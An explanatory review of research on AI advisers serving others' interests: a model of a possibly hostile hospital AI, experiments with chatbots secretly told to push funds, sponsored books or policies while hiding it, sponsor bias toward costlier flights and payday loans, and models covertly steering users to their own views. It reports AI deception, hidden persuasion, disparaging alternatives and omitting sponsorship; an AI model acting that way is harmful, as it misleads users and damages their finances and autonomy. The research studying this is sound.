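Sometimes the user has only one assistant and doesn't know whether it shares her goals. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) model a hospital that must decide how much patient information to give to such an AI. The AI's goal is either to help or to do as much harm as possible, and it knows how the information relates to the need for treatment. The hospital gains 1 for treating a patient who needs it and loses 1 for treating one who doesn't. The hospital also knows what share of patients need treatment, so the AI's claims must be consistent with that share.

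Suppose 40% of patients need a treatment, and the hospital asks an AI about a characteristic that 40% of patients have. In the best case, the patients with the characteristic are exactly those who need treatment, the AI says so, and the hospital gains 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, a hostile AI says that nobody with the characteristic needs treatment and that two thirds of the others do. This fits what the hospital knows, because two thirds of 60% is 40%. The hospital then treats the 60% who don't need it and loses 0.6 per patient. Checking an AI's claims against known totals is therefore not enough to expose a lie.

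The hospital can limit the damage by limiting how many patients the AI can influence. If it provides only a characteristic that singles out slightly less than 20% of patients, the AI can't persuade it to treat everyone else, because more than 40% of all patients would have to need treatment. The most it can gain or lose is then about 0.2 per patient. If the hospital weighs the best and worst cases by the probability that the AI is friendly or hostile, it should:

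- give the AI the more informative characteristic if the probability of hostility is below 1/3
- give it only the narrower one if the probability is between 1/3 and 1/2
- give it no information if the probability is above 1/2

If fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients need treatment, the middle option is never strictly best, and the hospital should switch directly from full trust to no trust at 1/2.

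A seller's chatbot is rarely this hostile, because harming the user does not in itself benefit the seller. The model is therefore too pessimistic for most commercial advice, but the same remedy applies. A saver who doubts her assistant can let it decide about £1,000 instead of £10,000.

### What the user would have to know

In these models the user knows the size of the adviser's bias, but real users seldom do. Suppose an assistant adds 0.12 to every figure, as the language models did in the benchmark. A user who subtracts exactly 0.12 loses nothing, and one who takes the figure at face value loses 0.0144. But a user who suspects a bias of 0.30 and subtracts that much ends up 0.18 too low and loses 0.0324, more than twice as much as the trusting user. If the true bias is 0.40, a user who takes the figures at face value loses up to 0.16, far more than if she ignored them. A user who doesn't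 know the size of the bias can't tell whether to trust the assistant, correct its advice or ignore it.

She would have trouble finding out, because people tend to expect an assistant to choose as they would, and Jones and colleagues' participants could not tell an adviser's mistakes from deliberate deception. If an assistant leans towards whatever the user already believes, the user cannot correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount. Even when people know whose interests an assistant serves, they often fail to discount its advice.

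## Chatbots told to promote a fund or a book, and what disclosure does

In the game-theory models, a user who knows how her adviser is biased can correct for it. If real users learn about a bias, it is usually through a disclosure, such as a "Sponsored" label or a notice that the adviser earns a commission. Three experiments from 2026 tested whether disclosure makes people less likely to follow a chatbot that serves someone else. Disclosure had no clear effect when people chose a fund or a book, but a blunter notice roughly halved a chatbot's influence on political opinions.

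### Two funds and two fees

Most investments have no single right answer, because people differ in how much risk they want. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, therefore designed a choice between two funds in which one was better for everybody. Participants received 100 tokens in each of six periods, and 400 tokens were worth £1. They first fixed how many tokens, from 15 to 100, they would put into an index fund every period. The rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same fictitious index:

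- Provider A charged 2 tokens on each payment and 9% of the final value.
- Provider B charged 6 tokens on each payment and 3% of the final value.

Suppose someone pays in *x* tokens each period. The provider deducts a fixed fee β from each payment, the remainder grows with the index, and at the end the provider takes a share α of the total. She receives:

(*x* − β) × (1 − α) × *G*

Here *G* is the growth of the index, added up over the six payments. It is the same for both providers, so the one with the larger value of (*x* − β) × (1 − α) pays her more whether the market rises or falls. Provider A is better if

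*x* < [β_B(1 − α_B) − β_A(1 − α_A)] / (α_A − α_B)

With the fees above, the threshold is (6 × 0.97 − 2 × 0.91) / (0.09 − 0.03) = 4 / 0.06, or about 66.7 tokens. Two examples, one on each side of it, show the difference:

| Tokens paid in each period | With Provider A, before growth | With Provider B, before growth | Better provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 × 0.91 = 43.68 | 44 × 0.97 = 42.68 | A |
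| 90 | 88 × 0.91 = 80.08 | 84 × 0.97 = 81.48 | B |

The choice looks like a trade-off because each provider has one lower fee. Once an investor has fixed her payment, the answer doesn't depend on how the market will do or how much risk she likes, though she may think it does. With these fees, she can use a shortcut and convert the fixed fee into a percentage of her payment, then add the other fee. For a payment of 50 tokens, that gives 4% + 9% = 13% for A and 12% + 3% = 15% for B.

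### How much the chatbot changed investors' choices

Greubel and colleagues ran the experiment online in April and May 2026. One group of 300 investors had no advice, and 63.7% of them chose the better provider. Another 600 had to consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which had access to the fees and the investor's payment. Hidden instructions told it to promote either provider A or provider B, chosen at random, but gave it no arguments or tactics. The same model found the better provider 99% of the time when the researchers simply asked for it, so inability does not explain its bad recommendations.

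A further 600 investors used the same chatbot but learned that it belonged to their bank, and that another participant, who played the bank, would receive a bonus depending on their choice. The remaining investors exchanged messages with a human adviser, who earned £2.50 if they chose the provider assigned to him. They also knew that a bonus was involved. The percentages who chose the better provider were:

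| Adviser | When the adviser promoted the better provider | When the adviser promoted the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 87.2 | 34.4 |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0 | 35.2 |
| Paid lay adviser | 80.1 | 48.8 |
| Paid professional adviser | 82.2 | 38.4 |

Compared with no advice, the chatbot raised the share of right choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better provider and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Disclosing the bank's interest made no significant difference in either case. Lay advisers influenced people clearly less than the chatbot did. The comparison with professionals is less certain because that group had only 200 investors. Professionals were about as good as the chatbot at selling the worse provider, and the small difference could be due to chance.

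Investors learned from the disclosure that the bank would gain from one of the two providers, but not which one. Without knowing the direction of the bias, they could not correct the advice by discounting it, as a user in the game-theory models would. They could only have trusted it less in general or done the arithmetic themselves.

The investors also had little reason to check the advice, and most sent the chatbot only one or a few messages. If the index grew at its average rate, the wrong choice cost about 3 pence for someone who paid in 50 tokens, and at most about 9 pence for anyone. Someone with real savings would have more reason to check, since the same 2.3% loss on £10,000 would be £230.

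Greubel and colleagues doubt that financial knowledge is enough to protect investors. Their evidence comes from people who invested at least 67 tokens, for whom fund B was better. Without advice, 87.7% of them chose B, but only about 48% did when the chatbot promoted fund A. These people may not have understood the problem very well, though. Among people who invested less, for whom A was better, 71.9% of those without advice also chose B. Most people in both groups may simply have preferred B's lower management fee, an explanation that Greubel and colleagues also consider. Someone who chooses by fee is right only if she invests enough, and she has no calculation of her own to weigh against the chatbot's argument.

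Honest advice helped so much for the same reason. When the chatbot promoted the better provider, those who paid in less made the right choice 74.4% of the time, up from 28.1%, and 85.6% of the time with the bank's chatbot. Users of the chatbot without a disclosed interest rated their satisfaction at 4.08 on a five-point scale after good advice and 3.75 after bad advice, so they noticed little of the difference.

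The transcripts partly explain why the chatbot was more persuasive than the human advisers. Investors sent about as many messages to the chatbot as to the human advisers, though the chatbot tended to write longer replies. The types of argument used explained almost none of the difference in persuasiveness. GPT-5 mini rated how persuasive each conversation was, and the chatbot averaged 6.22 out of 9 while the human advisers averaged 4.73. Controlling for these ratings reduced the chatbot's advantage from 12.2 to 2.2 percentage points, but the model was partly rating its own advice, which weakens this evidence. Ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results, but neither set of ratings can show whether people responded to the wording or trusted an AI more.

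### Sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a disclosure that revealed the direction of the bias. In January and February 2026, 2,012 American e-book readers each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the displayed titles to be sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2. The results did not differ significantly between models.

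| Condition | Chose a sponsored book (%) | Detection score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books listed first | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Chat, sponsored books shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| Chat, model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7 | 9.5 |

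Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Listing sponsored books first, on the search page or in the chat, hardly changed that rate, while active persuasion roughly tripled it.

The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and people who had noticed nothing scored zero. When the model tried to persuade participants without a warning, only 22.3% noticed a bias, but 80.1% of the books those people named were sponsored. The main difficulty was therefore that people did not suspect anything. Models instructed to hide their aim persuaded fewer people, but the rate of 40.7% was still twice what chance would produce, and even fewer people noticed the bias.

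The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels. This difference was not statistically significant, but given the margins of error in the two groups, the true reduction could be as large as 12 points. The comparison is also weakened because the researchers ran the labelled condition about two weeks after the unlabelled one instead of assigning people to the two at random.

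Labels might do little partly because a label on a sponsored book does not alert readers when the model undersells the other books. The models praised sponsored books, but they also attached caveats or warnings to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and often described the unsponsored books in a few flat words. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the models disparaged the others more, although the researchers did not vary the tactics at random. In the labelled condition, the models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

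After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no significant difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had really convinced people, because those who had been talked into a book valued it as much as those who had chosen freely. But about two thirds of participants gave up a book that cost $7.40 on average for $1, so many probably did not care much which book they had chosen.

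The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by 1.2 percentage points after search, 3.2 points after neutral placement in the chat and about 5 points after each kind of persuasion. In the persuasion conditions, roughly one in seven of those who had first kept their book changed their mind. The drop was as large among people who had seen the labels all along, which suggests that they had not understood from the labels what the chatbot was doing.

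The book experiment shows that a chatbot can steer people, but not that it left them worse off. The sponsored titles were chosen at random from books that matched the reader's request, so on average they probably suited the reader about as well as the others. A reader who knows that a book is sponsored but likes the sound of it has no strong reason to reject it. Following the chatbot was clearly a mistake only in the fund experiment, where one provider was worse for everyone.

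### Telling people that the chatbot wants to change their minds

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a much more explicit notice. In late July 2026, 1,500 adults in the UK rated their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and rated the policy again. The chatbot argued for the policy with facts and evidence. All participants knew the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy, but the chatbot had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them.

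One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card before the chat and a banner during it, both stating that the conversation partner was an AI chatbot. This is roughly the information that EU law has required for most chatbots since August 2026. For the third group, the card also said "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." It named the position the chatbot would defend, quoted its instructions, and warned that the chatbot would use facts and expert opinions to persuade and would not admit to its aim. The banner repeated that the chatbot had instructions to change the participant's opinion. Everyone who saw a card had to keep it open for at least ten seconds.

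| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" | 13.1 |
| "AI-generated", with the persuasive aim, position and method | 6.3 |

The plain AI label made no difference, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points either way. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but almost everyone realised they were talking to an AI even without one.

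The fuller notice reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with no notice (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2). People who saw it mentally argued more against the chatbot and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also spent slightly more time in the chat than the others, so they were not simply ending it early. The estimated effect was a reduction on all 60 policies. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr mostly chose policies on which a chatbot had been especially persuasive in earlier research, so both the persuasion and the reduction may be smaller on other subjects.

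Some of the reduction may also come from people underreporting how much their opinions changed. Someone who has just read that a chatbot is meant to change her opinion may not want to admit that it did. This explanation fits the other two experiments less well, because participants in those made a choice with a small reward attached. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices.

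### Why the notices had different effects

The results for books and opinions are closer than "no significant effect" and "half" suggest. In the book experiment, persuasion raised the share of sponsored choices by 34.4 points over neutral placement. The labels removed 5.7 of these points, or about 17%, though the true figure could be as high as 36% given the margin of error. The fuller notice in the opinion experiment removed about 54% of the chatbot's influence, though the true figure could be as low as 35%. The notice therefore probably worked better than the labels, but the data do not show how much better.

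The notices differed most in their content. Investors learned that someone had an interest in their choice, and readers also learned which books served that interest. Only participants in the opinion experiment learned that the chatbot would deliberately try to change their minds and hide that it was doing so. Salvi and colleagues suggest that their readers noticed the labels but did not consider them when judging the chatbot's descriptions. The control group in the opinion experiment supports this explanation, because the chatbot moved them by 12.6 points even though they knew they were talking to a campaign. Knowing whose side an adviser is on seems to reduce its influence less than being told to expect persuasion.

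Timing explains little, because people in all three experiments received the notice before the advice. The readers also saw labels while choosing, much as the others saw a banner. The compulsory ten seconds may have helped people take in the fuller notice, but the plain AI label stayed on screen just as long and had no effect.

The effect of disclosure probably also depends on what a suspicious person can do instead of following the advice. Someone who distrusts an argument about a policy can keep her existing opinion, but a reader choosing between unfamiliar books has no earlier choice to return to and knows about them only from the chatbot she distrusts. Salvi and colleagues had asked participants not to look books up elsewhere. An investor can work out a fund's fees, but few people seem to have done so. Even a very explicit notice might therefore change purchases less than opinions, unless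 the user also has a source of information that the seller does not control.

None of the experiments varied these differences separately, so they don't show how much each contributes. A direct test would give the investors a card stating that the chatbot has instructions to sell them Provider A.

Such a card would not necessarily help them. If it halved the chatbot's influence, then for every 100 investors it would prevent about 15 wrong choices when the chatbot promoted the worse provider, but also about 12 right choices when the chatbot promoted the better one. Investors would benefit overall only if the chatbot promoted the worse provider more than about 45% of the time. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr likewise measured how far people moved, but not whether they moved towards something true. When disclosure makes people follow an adviser less often, their reliance becomes more appropriate only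 if the adviser is usually wrong or they can use the notice to tell when it is wrong.

### What models do when the operator only hints

In the persuasion experiments, the researchers ordered the model to promote something. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, studied what models do when an operator only encourages them to favour its sponsors. They had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants, with a system prompt that suggested prioritising certain airlines. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at little more than half the price.

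Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight over half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models recommended it to 64.1% of users whose messages suggested they were well off and to 48.6% of those who seemed poorer. The models may have treated wealth as a sign that price mattered less, though the users had not said it did.

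In another test, the user asked to book a specific flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. On average, 65% of these answers did not make clear that the alternative was sponsored, and 21% left out its price. The researchers found no false statements about prices, times or stopovers, so a user who checked the facts in such an answer would find no errors.

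Wu and colleagues also tested whether models would promote a sponsor's product that would probably harm the user. A person in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans, if this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended them, but all the other models tested did so at least 60% of the time. The condition about the user's benefit allowed the models to refuse, so obedience alone doesn't explain their recommendations.

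Operators can influence this behaviour, but not reliably. When the system prompt instructed the models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues do not explain this result.

Users can reduce sponsored recommendations themselves. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated the flight test on ten models with freely available weights and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The ten models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the two OpenAI models 53.0%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1.0% and 0%, respectively. This request probably works because it makes the model list both prices side by side before it recommends anything.

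A table helps most when the products differ in a single obvious number. The investors in Greubel and colleagues' experiment could see both fees and still chose badly, so the woman with the savings should ask for the total cost on £10,000 rather than a list of charges. A table also can't include a fund that the bank has withheld from its chatbot. A fair comparison of payday lenders does little for someone in debt who shouldn't borrow from any of them.

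The exact percentages in these tests deserve some caution. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, a fault in the automatic grading produced a rate of only 4.7% for sponsored recommendations. The models that both groups tested also have successors, which may behave differently. But results varied widely among models of the same generation, so a user can't infer how one assistant treats sponsors from how another does.

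### Advertising in chatbots in late 2026

Ads are now a normal part of some widely used assistants. Maier and colleagues report that Google put ads on the desktop version of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, in May 2025 and had extended them to 11 more countries by December 2025. Southern (2026) reports in *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* that by November 2026 ads also appeared in AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

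According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026 and has been extending them to other countries. Adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan may see ads, while subscribers to Plus, Pro and the business and education plans do not. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages and features. An ad normally appears below the answer, with a label. OpenAI is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image, and *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) describes a test of ads shown while users wait for a response.

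OpenAI chooses ads partly by what the user is discussing and partly by how much advertisers bid. If the user has left personalisation on, it can also use their past chats and ChatGPT's saved memories about them. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model works out what the user wants over several messages and then runs the auction. Advertisers do not see the conversation.

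OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that they run on separate systems, and that advertisers cannot change or rank what the chatbot writes. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, its announcement of the test, OpenAI says it optimises answers for "what's most helpful to you". If this is accurate, ChatGPT's ads are much more like the neutral placement in the book experiment, which barely changed what people chose, than the persuasion that tripled sponsored choices. The comparison is imperfect because Salvi and colleagues picked sponsored books at random, while OpenAI picks ads to fit the conversation. Users have to take the separation on trust, since they can't inspect either system.

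The woman with £10,000 might well see a financial ad if she uses the free plan in a country where OpenAI shows ads. The company keeps ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, but its help page does not list personal finance as an excluded topic. OpenAI also accepts some financial advertisers that meet its criteria, so an ad for a bank's fund could appear just below an answer about where to invest.

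She would still be in a better position than a user of the bank's own chatbot. ChatGPT cannot see the ad by default, but she can share it and ask how the fund compares with others. OpenAI says advertisers have no influence on that answer either. A user who asks the bank's chatbot about the fund is asking a model that has been instructed to promote it.

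## Assistants with opinions of their own on contested questions

An assistant can lean towards one answer even when no seller or campaign has told it to. A model that has to choose a side on a political or moral question usually picks the same side each time. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, November 2026) measured how far these positions affect the advice that models give. The study used 220 questions without an agreed answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt and whether it is acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay. There were 50 questions each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices, and 20 on how far to trust AI.

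### Separating the model's influence from the user's

The researchers wrote two opposing positions for each question and put it to six models in four ways, each time in a new conversation:

- Forced choice: the model has to pick one of the two positions, which then counts as its own side.
- Advocacy: the user asks for the strongest argument for one position.
- Hypothetical: the user says that someone has asked her the question, mentions which way she leans and asks for help thinking it through.
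- Advice: the user asks for the same help, but the decision is her own.

In the last three framings, they asked each question with the user on either side. Two other language models scored how strongly each reply supported one position or the other, from −4 to +4, where a positive score means support for the side the model had picked. Each pair of replies gives two measures:

- own influence = (score when the user agrees with the model + score when she disagrees) / 2
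- user influence = (score when the user agrees with the model − score when she disagrees) / 2

Suppose an assistant picks shares over property in a forced choice. When the woman with £10,000 leans towards shares, its reply scores +3, and when she leans towards property, it scores −1. The assistant's influence is (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and hers is (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The advice moves with her opinion, but it is one point closer to shares than it would be if the assistant favoured neither. An assistant that fully supported whatever she said would score +4 and −4, so its influence would be 0 and hers 4.

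### Six models, three ways of responding

In the advocacy framing, all six models argued for either side almost equally well. User influence averaged 3.87 out of 4, and own influence was close to zero. The models differed much more when the user asked for help thinking a question through. For the policy questions in the hypothetical framing, the results were:

| Model | Strength of its forced choice | Own influence | User influence | Replies without a verdict (%) |
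|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 3.37 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3 |
| Ministral 14B | 2.84 | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.69 | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.76 | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.96 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.03 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88 |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly followed the user, Sonnet and Muse rarely reached a verdict, and Grok pushed its own view. Pradhan and colleagues write that Grok "overrides" the user, but it did so only on some questions, not on average. Based on its two figures, Grok's average score was about +2.9 when the user agreed with it and +0.1 when the user disagreed, so its replies to dissenting users were roughly balanced on average. On student debt, however, all six of its replies opened with "No", whichever way the user leaned.

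Sonnet and Muse look almost the same in these results, but for different reasons. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4%. So Sonnet mostly had weak positions, while Muse had strong ones that did not appear in its replies.

When the decision was the user's own, user influence fell by another half point on average across all questions, while own influence stayed about the same. Pradhan and colleagues suspect that the models respond to the higher stakes, but they did not test this.

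The models' own opinions influenced their advice most on moral dilemmas and least on policy. This may be partly because some of the dilemmas are less open to debate than the study assumes. In one, an executive can secretly look at a competitor's confidential information before an investment. Sonnet advised against it regardless of the user's opinion, pointing out that it is probably illegal. A high score for own influence therefore does not always mean that a model has imposed its preferences on the user.

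Since every model can argue for either side, Pradhan and colleagues conclude that the differences come from training rather than ability. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They gave American survey questions to three older models, before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. The models' answers were mostly near the political centre before this training and close to those of self-described strong Democrats afterwards.

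### Arguing against the user without stating a view

In the hypothetical framing, 31% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, and 85% of these did not say that the model held a view of its own. Sonnet stated its view in 42% of its critical replies, while the other models did so in 0 to 9%. Without Sonnet, the 85% would be about 95%.

The models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when it conflicted with their own, but in only 16% when the two agreed, so they were not simply testing every opinion equally hard.

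Some of what Pradhan and colleagues call covert steering is easy to see. A user who favours cancelling student debt can tell that Grok disagrees with her when it answers "No", even if it presents its verdict as fact rather than opinion. The steering is harder to notice in Sonnet's replies about whether it is acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay. When a user thought it was unacceptable, Sonnet offered to test that view and ended by suggesting that asking is fine if done tactfully. It told a user with the opposite view much the same. Each user would have seen a balanced discussion, and only someone comparing the two replies could tell that both favoured the side Sonnet had picked.

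### Reading a model's position from its internal activity

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in each of its layers before it writes a word. The researchers could record these numbers for Ministral, Muse and Qwen because those models' weights are public. They knew from the forced choices whether the user's opinion in each request matched the model's side. They then fitted a probe, a simple formula that multiplies each number by a set amount and adds up the results, so that the total was high when the two matched and low otherwise.

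The probe also worked on questions it had not been fitted on. On the policy questions, it identified Ministral's side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. Ministral followed users so closely that a reader could hardly have guessed its side from its replies. A probe fitted on one framing also worked on the others, so the information about Ministral's side was present even when the model was arguing for the opposite side.

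A probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. The researchers therefore pushed the activations away from the pattern for the model's own side while it was writing. In the hypothetical framing, this moved Qwen's average score from +1.29 to −1.76. Ministral's advice also reversed, but Muse's hardly changed. A random push of the same strength had no such effect, and the real push made almost no difference when the models were arguing for an assigned side.

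This is good evidence that the pattern can affect advice, but weaker evidence that it normally does. The push was three times as large as the natural difference between agreement and disagreement, and it garbled about half of Ministral's replies. A push half as strong left 96% of them readable and had a similar but smaller effect on the advice. When the researchers deleted the pattern instead of pushing against it, the advice did not change. They suggest that the models store the same information in several places, but the models may also not depend much on this pattern. The researchers also acknowledge that the probe may partly detect something broader than agreement, such as the general character that training gives an assistant.

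### Slanted suggestions and summaries

No real users took part in that study, so it can't show whether a model's slant changes anyone's mind. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-3, a much older model. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions for continuing their text from a model with hidden instructions that slanted its suggestions for or against social media.

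The suggestions roughly doubled the odds that a sentence took the assistant's side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction. People wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and accepted only 11.5% whole, so they had not simply copied the suggestions. Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's opinion, and 30% of those who didn't, said its suggestions were not balanced.

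Jakesch and colleagues deliberately used a strongly slanted writing assistant and a topic on which few people have entrenched views, and they measured opinions minutes later. Their results show that an operator could use a writing assistant to influence users' opinions, but not how an ordinary assistant affects them.

Later experiments also found that slanted text can influence people. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock search results on debated issues. Those who saw an AI summary shifted their attitudes, intended behaviour and policy support towards its position. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle. Knowing about AI may offer a little protection. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) reports a weak link between knowledge of AI and how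 well people resisted a biased model.

Writing assistants can now produce the whole text, so people write less and have more to check. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals as a rating, bullet points or a paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then turned these into a paragraph, and the researchers asked people to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They made changes only 23% of the time, and most of these were small. Many may have been satisfied with the text, but any slant a model added usually stayed in.

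That slant may also be a reluctance to take sides. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that when people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among those who relied heavily on a model than among those who wrote without one.

A model can also change the tone of a text when it is only supposed to shorten it. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to label texts and their summaries as positive, neutral or negative, and the labels differed in 26.42% of cases. The models were mostly small, and the best known was GPT-3.5. In a separate test, 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading the original. UC San Diego's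 *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%.

The researchers chose examples in which the tone had changed drastically, for instance from negative to positive, so these figures do not describe the typical summary. An earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), found that only 1.4 to 2.2% of review summaries changed in this way. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would probably make people less likely to buy. The researchers also tested 18 ways to reduce such distortions, but none worked for every model and task.

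### Conversations without instructions to persuade

In most of these experiments, researchers created or selected the slant. Aldahoul and colleagues also tested models they had not told to take a side. They had 1,523 Americans consider proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, mostly after a three-minute conversation with a model. For each topic, the researchers chose models whose measured positions were especially conservative or liberal. They told some of these models to argue for their side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

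Models that were not instructed to argue had no detectable effect, with an estimated shift of −0.2 percentage points towards their side. Instructions to argue added 10.6 points. The average shift over both kinds of conversation was 3.5 points, which the researchers compare with the effect of campaign advertising. But this average is due to the instructed models, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use.

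A small effect is still possible. The margin of error allows for a shift of up to about 1.4 points, and some of the campaign advertisements that Aldahoul and colleagues cite had effects of only 0.8 to 2.3 points. Participants could answer only "support" or "oppose", so the experiment also could not detect whether they became more or less sure of the same opinion.

The effect is probably weak partly because models often say little about their positions in ordinary political conversations. When Aldahoul and colleagues put questions from 883 real ChatGPT conversations to five other models, an AI panel rated 64 to 80% of the replies as neutral. Pradhan and colleagues also found that models push their own views least on public policy, so the weak effect may not extend to moral dilemmas, where models push harder. Pradhan and colleagues cite earlier research in which ChatGPT's moral advice changed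 people's judgements even though they knew it came from a chatbot.

### Whether an assistant should push, follow or abstain

Pradhan and colleagues do not say which of the three kinds of behaviour is best. An assistant has some reason to push a view, because people often ask for help to find out what they have missed. A good friend helping someone with a decision they are likely to regret would say so. If the assistant has read more widely than the user, its disagreement may be the most useful part of the reply.

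The main objection is that wide reading does not entitle the assistant to decide questions of value. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* treats autonomy as a value in its own right, which gives people a right to self-determination and others a duty not to interfere. Hofmann's *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* (2026) warns of "algorithmic paternalism", in which AI systems shape or make people's decisions in ways that undermine their autonomy. Ordinary paternalism means overriding someone's choice for her own good, as when a doctor hides a treatment option from a patient. Hofmann argues that the algorithmic kind is distinctive because it is pervasive, complex and hard to see. Scale strengthens the objection, because one assistant can nudge millions of people in the same direction, far more than a friend with firm opinions could influence. Pradhan and colleagues fear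 that opinions will become more uniform as a result.

An assistant that adopts the user's view avoids this problem. She has to live with the decision, and she knows her own values better than the assistant does. If she has already thought the matter through and wants help organizing her reasons, an assistant that keeps reopening the question is a nuisance. But in these tests the user had said only that she was leaning one way, and Ministral, Qwen and GPT gave mostly arguments for that side. She could come away more confident without having heard a serious objection. Over-reliance is hard to notice here because she seems to be relying on her own judgment. Agreeing with users has other measurable effects, especially in personal conflicts.

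Withholding an opinion makes most sense in politics. People generally expect civil servants to serve citizens of every party without telling them how to vote, and a company with hundreds of millions of users has similar reasons for restraint. An assistant that gives users on both sides the same arguments also cannot amplify anyone's opinion. But someone who has to choose between two software tools gains little from a reply that ends with "it depends". Withholding an opinion also doesn't guarantee neutrality, since a model can criticise one side more than the other without reaching a conclusion.

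How an assistant should behave therefore depends on the question. On software, a model has relevant knowledge and the user can test its advice, so a clear recommendation with reasons is usually best. On policy, where people often disagree about values, the case for setting out both sides and letting the user decide is stronger. Personal moral decisions are the hardest, because a model may let someone harm others if it stays silent, but may impose a view that many reasonable people reject if it speaks up. The models pushed their own views hardest on moral questions, yet Pradhan and colleagues found no public evaluation of contested moral advice like those that OpenAI and Anthropic have published for political bias.

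### What disclosing a view would require

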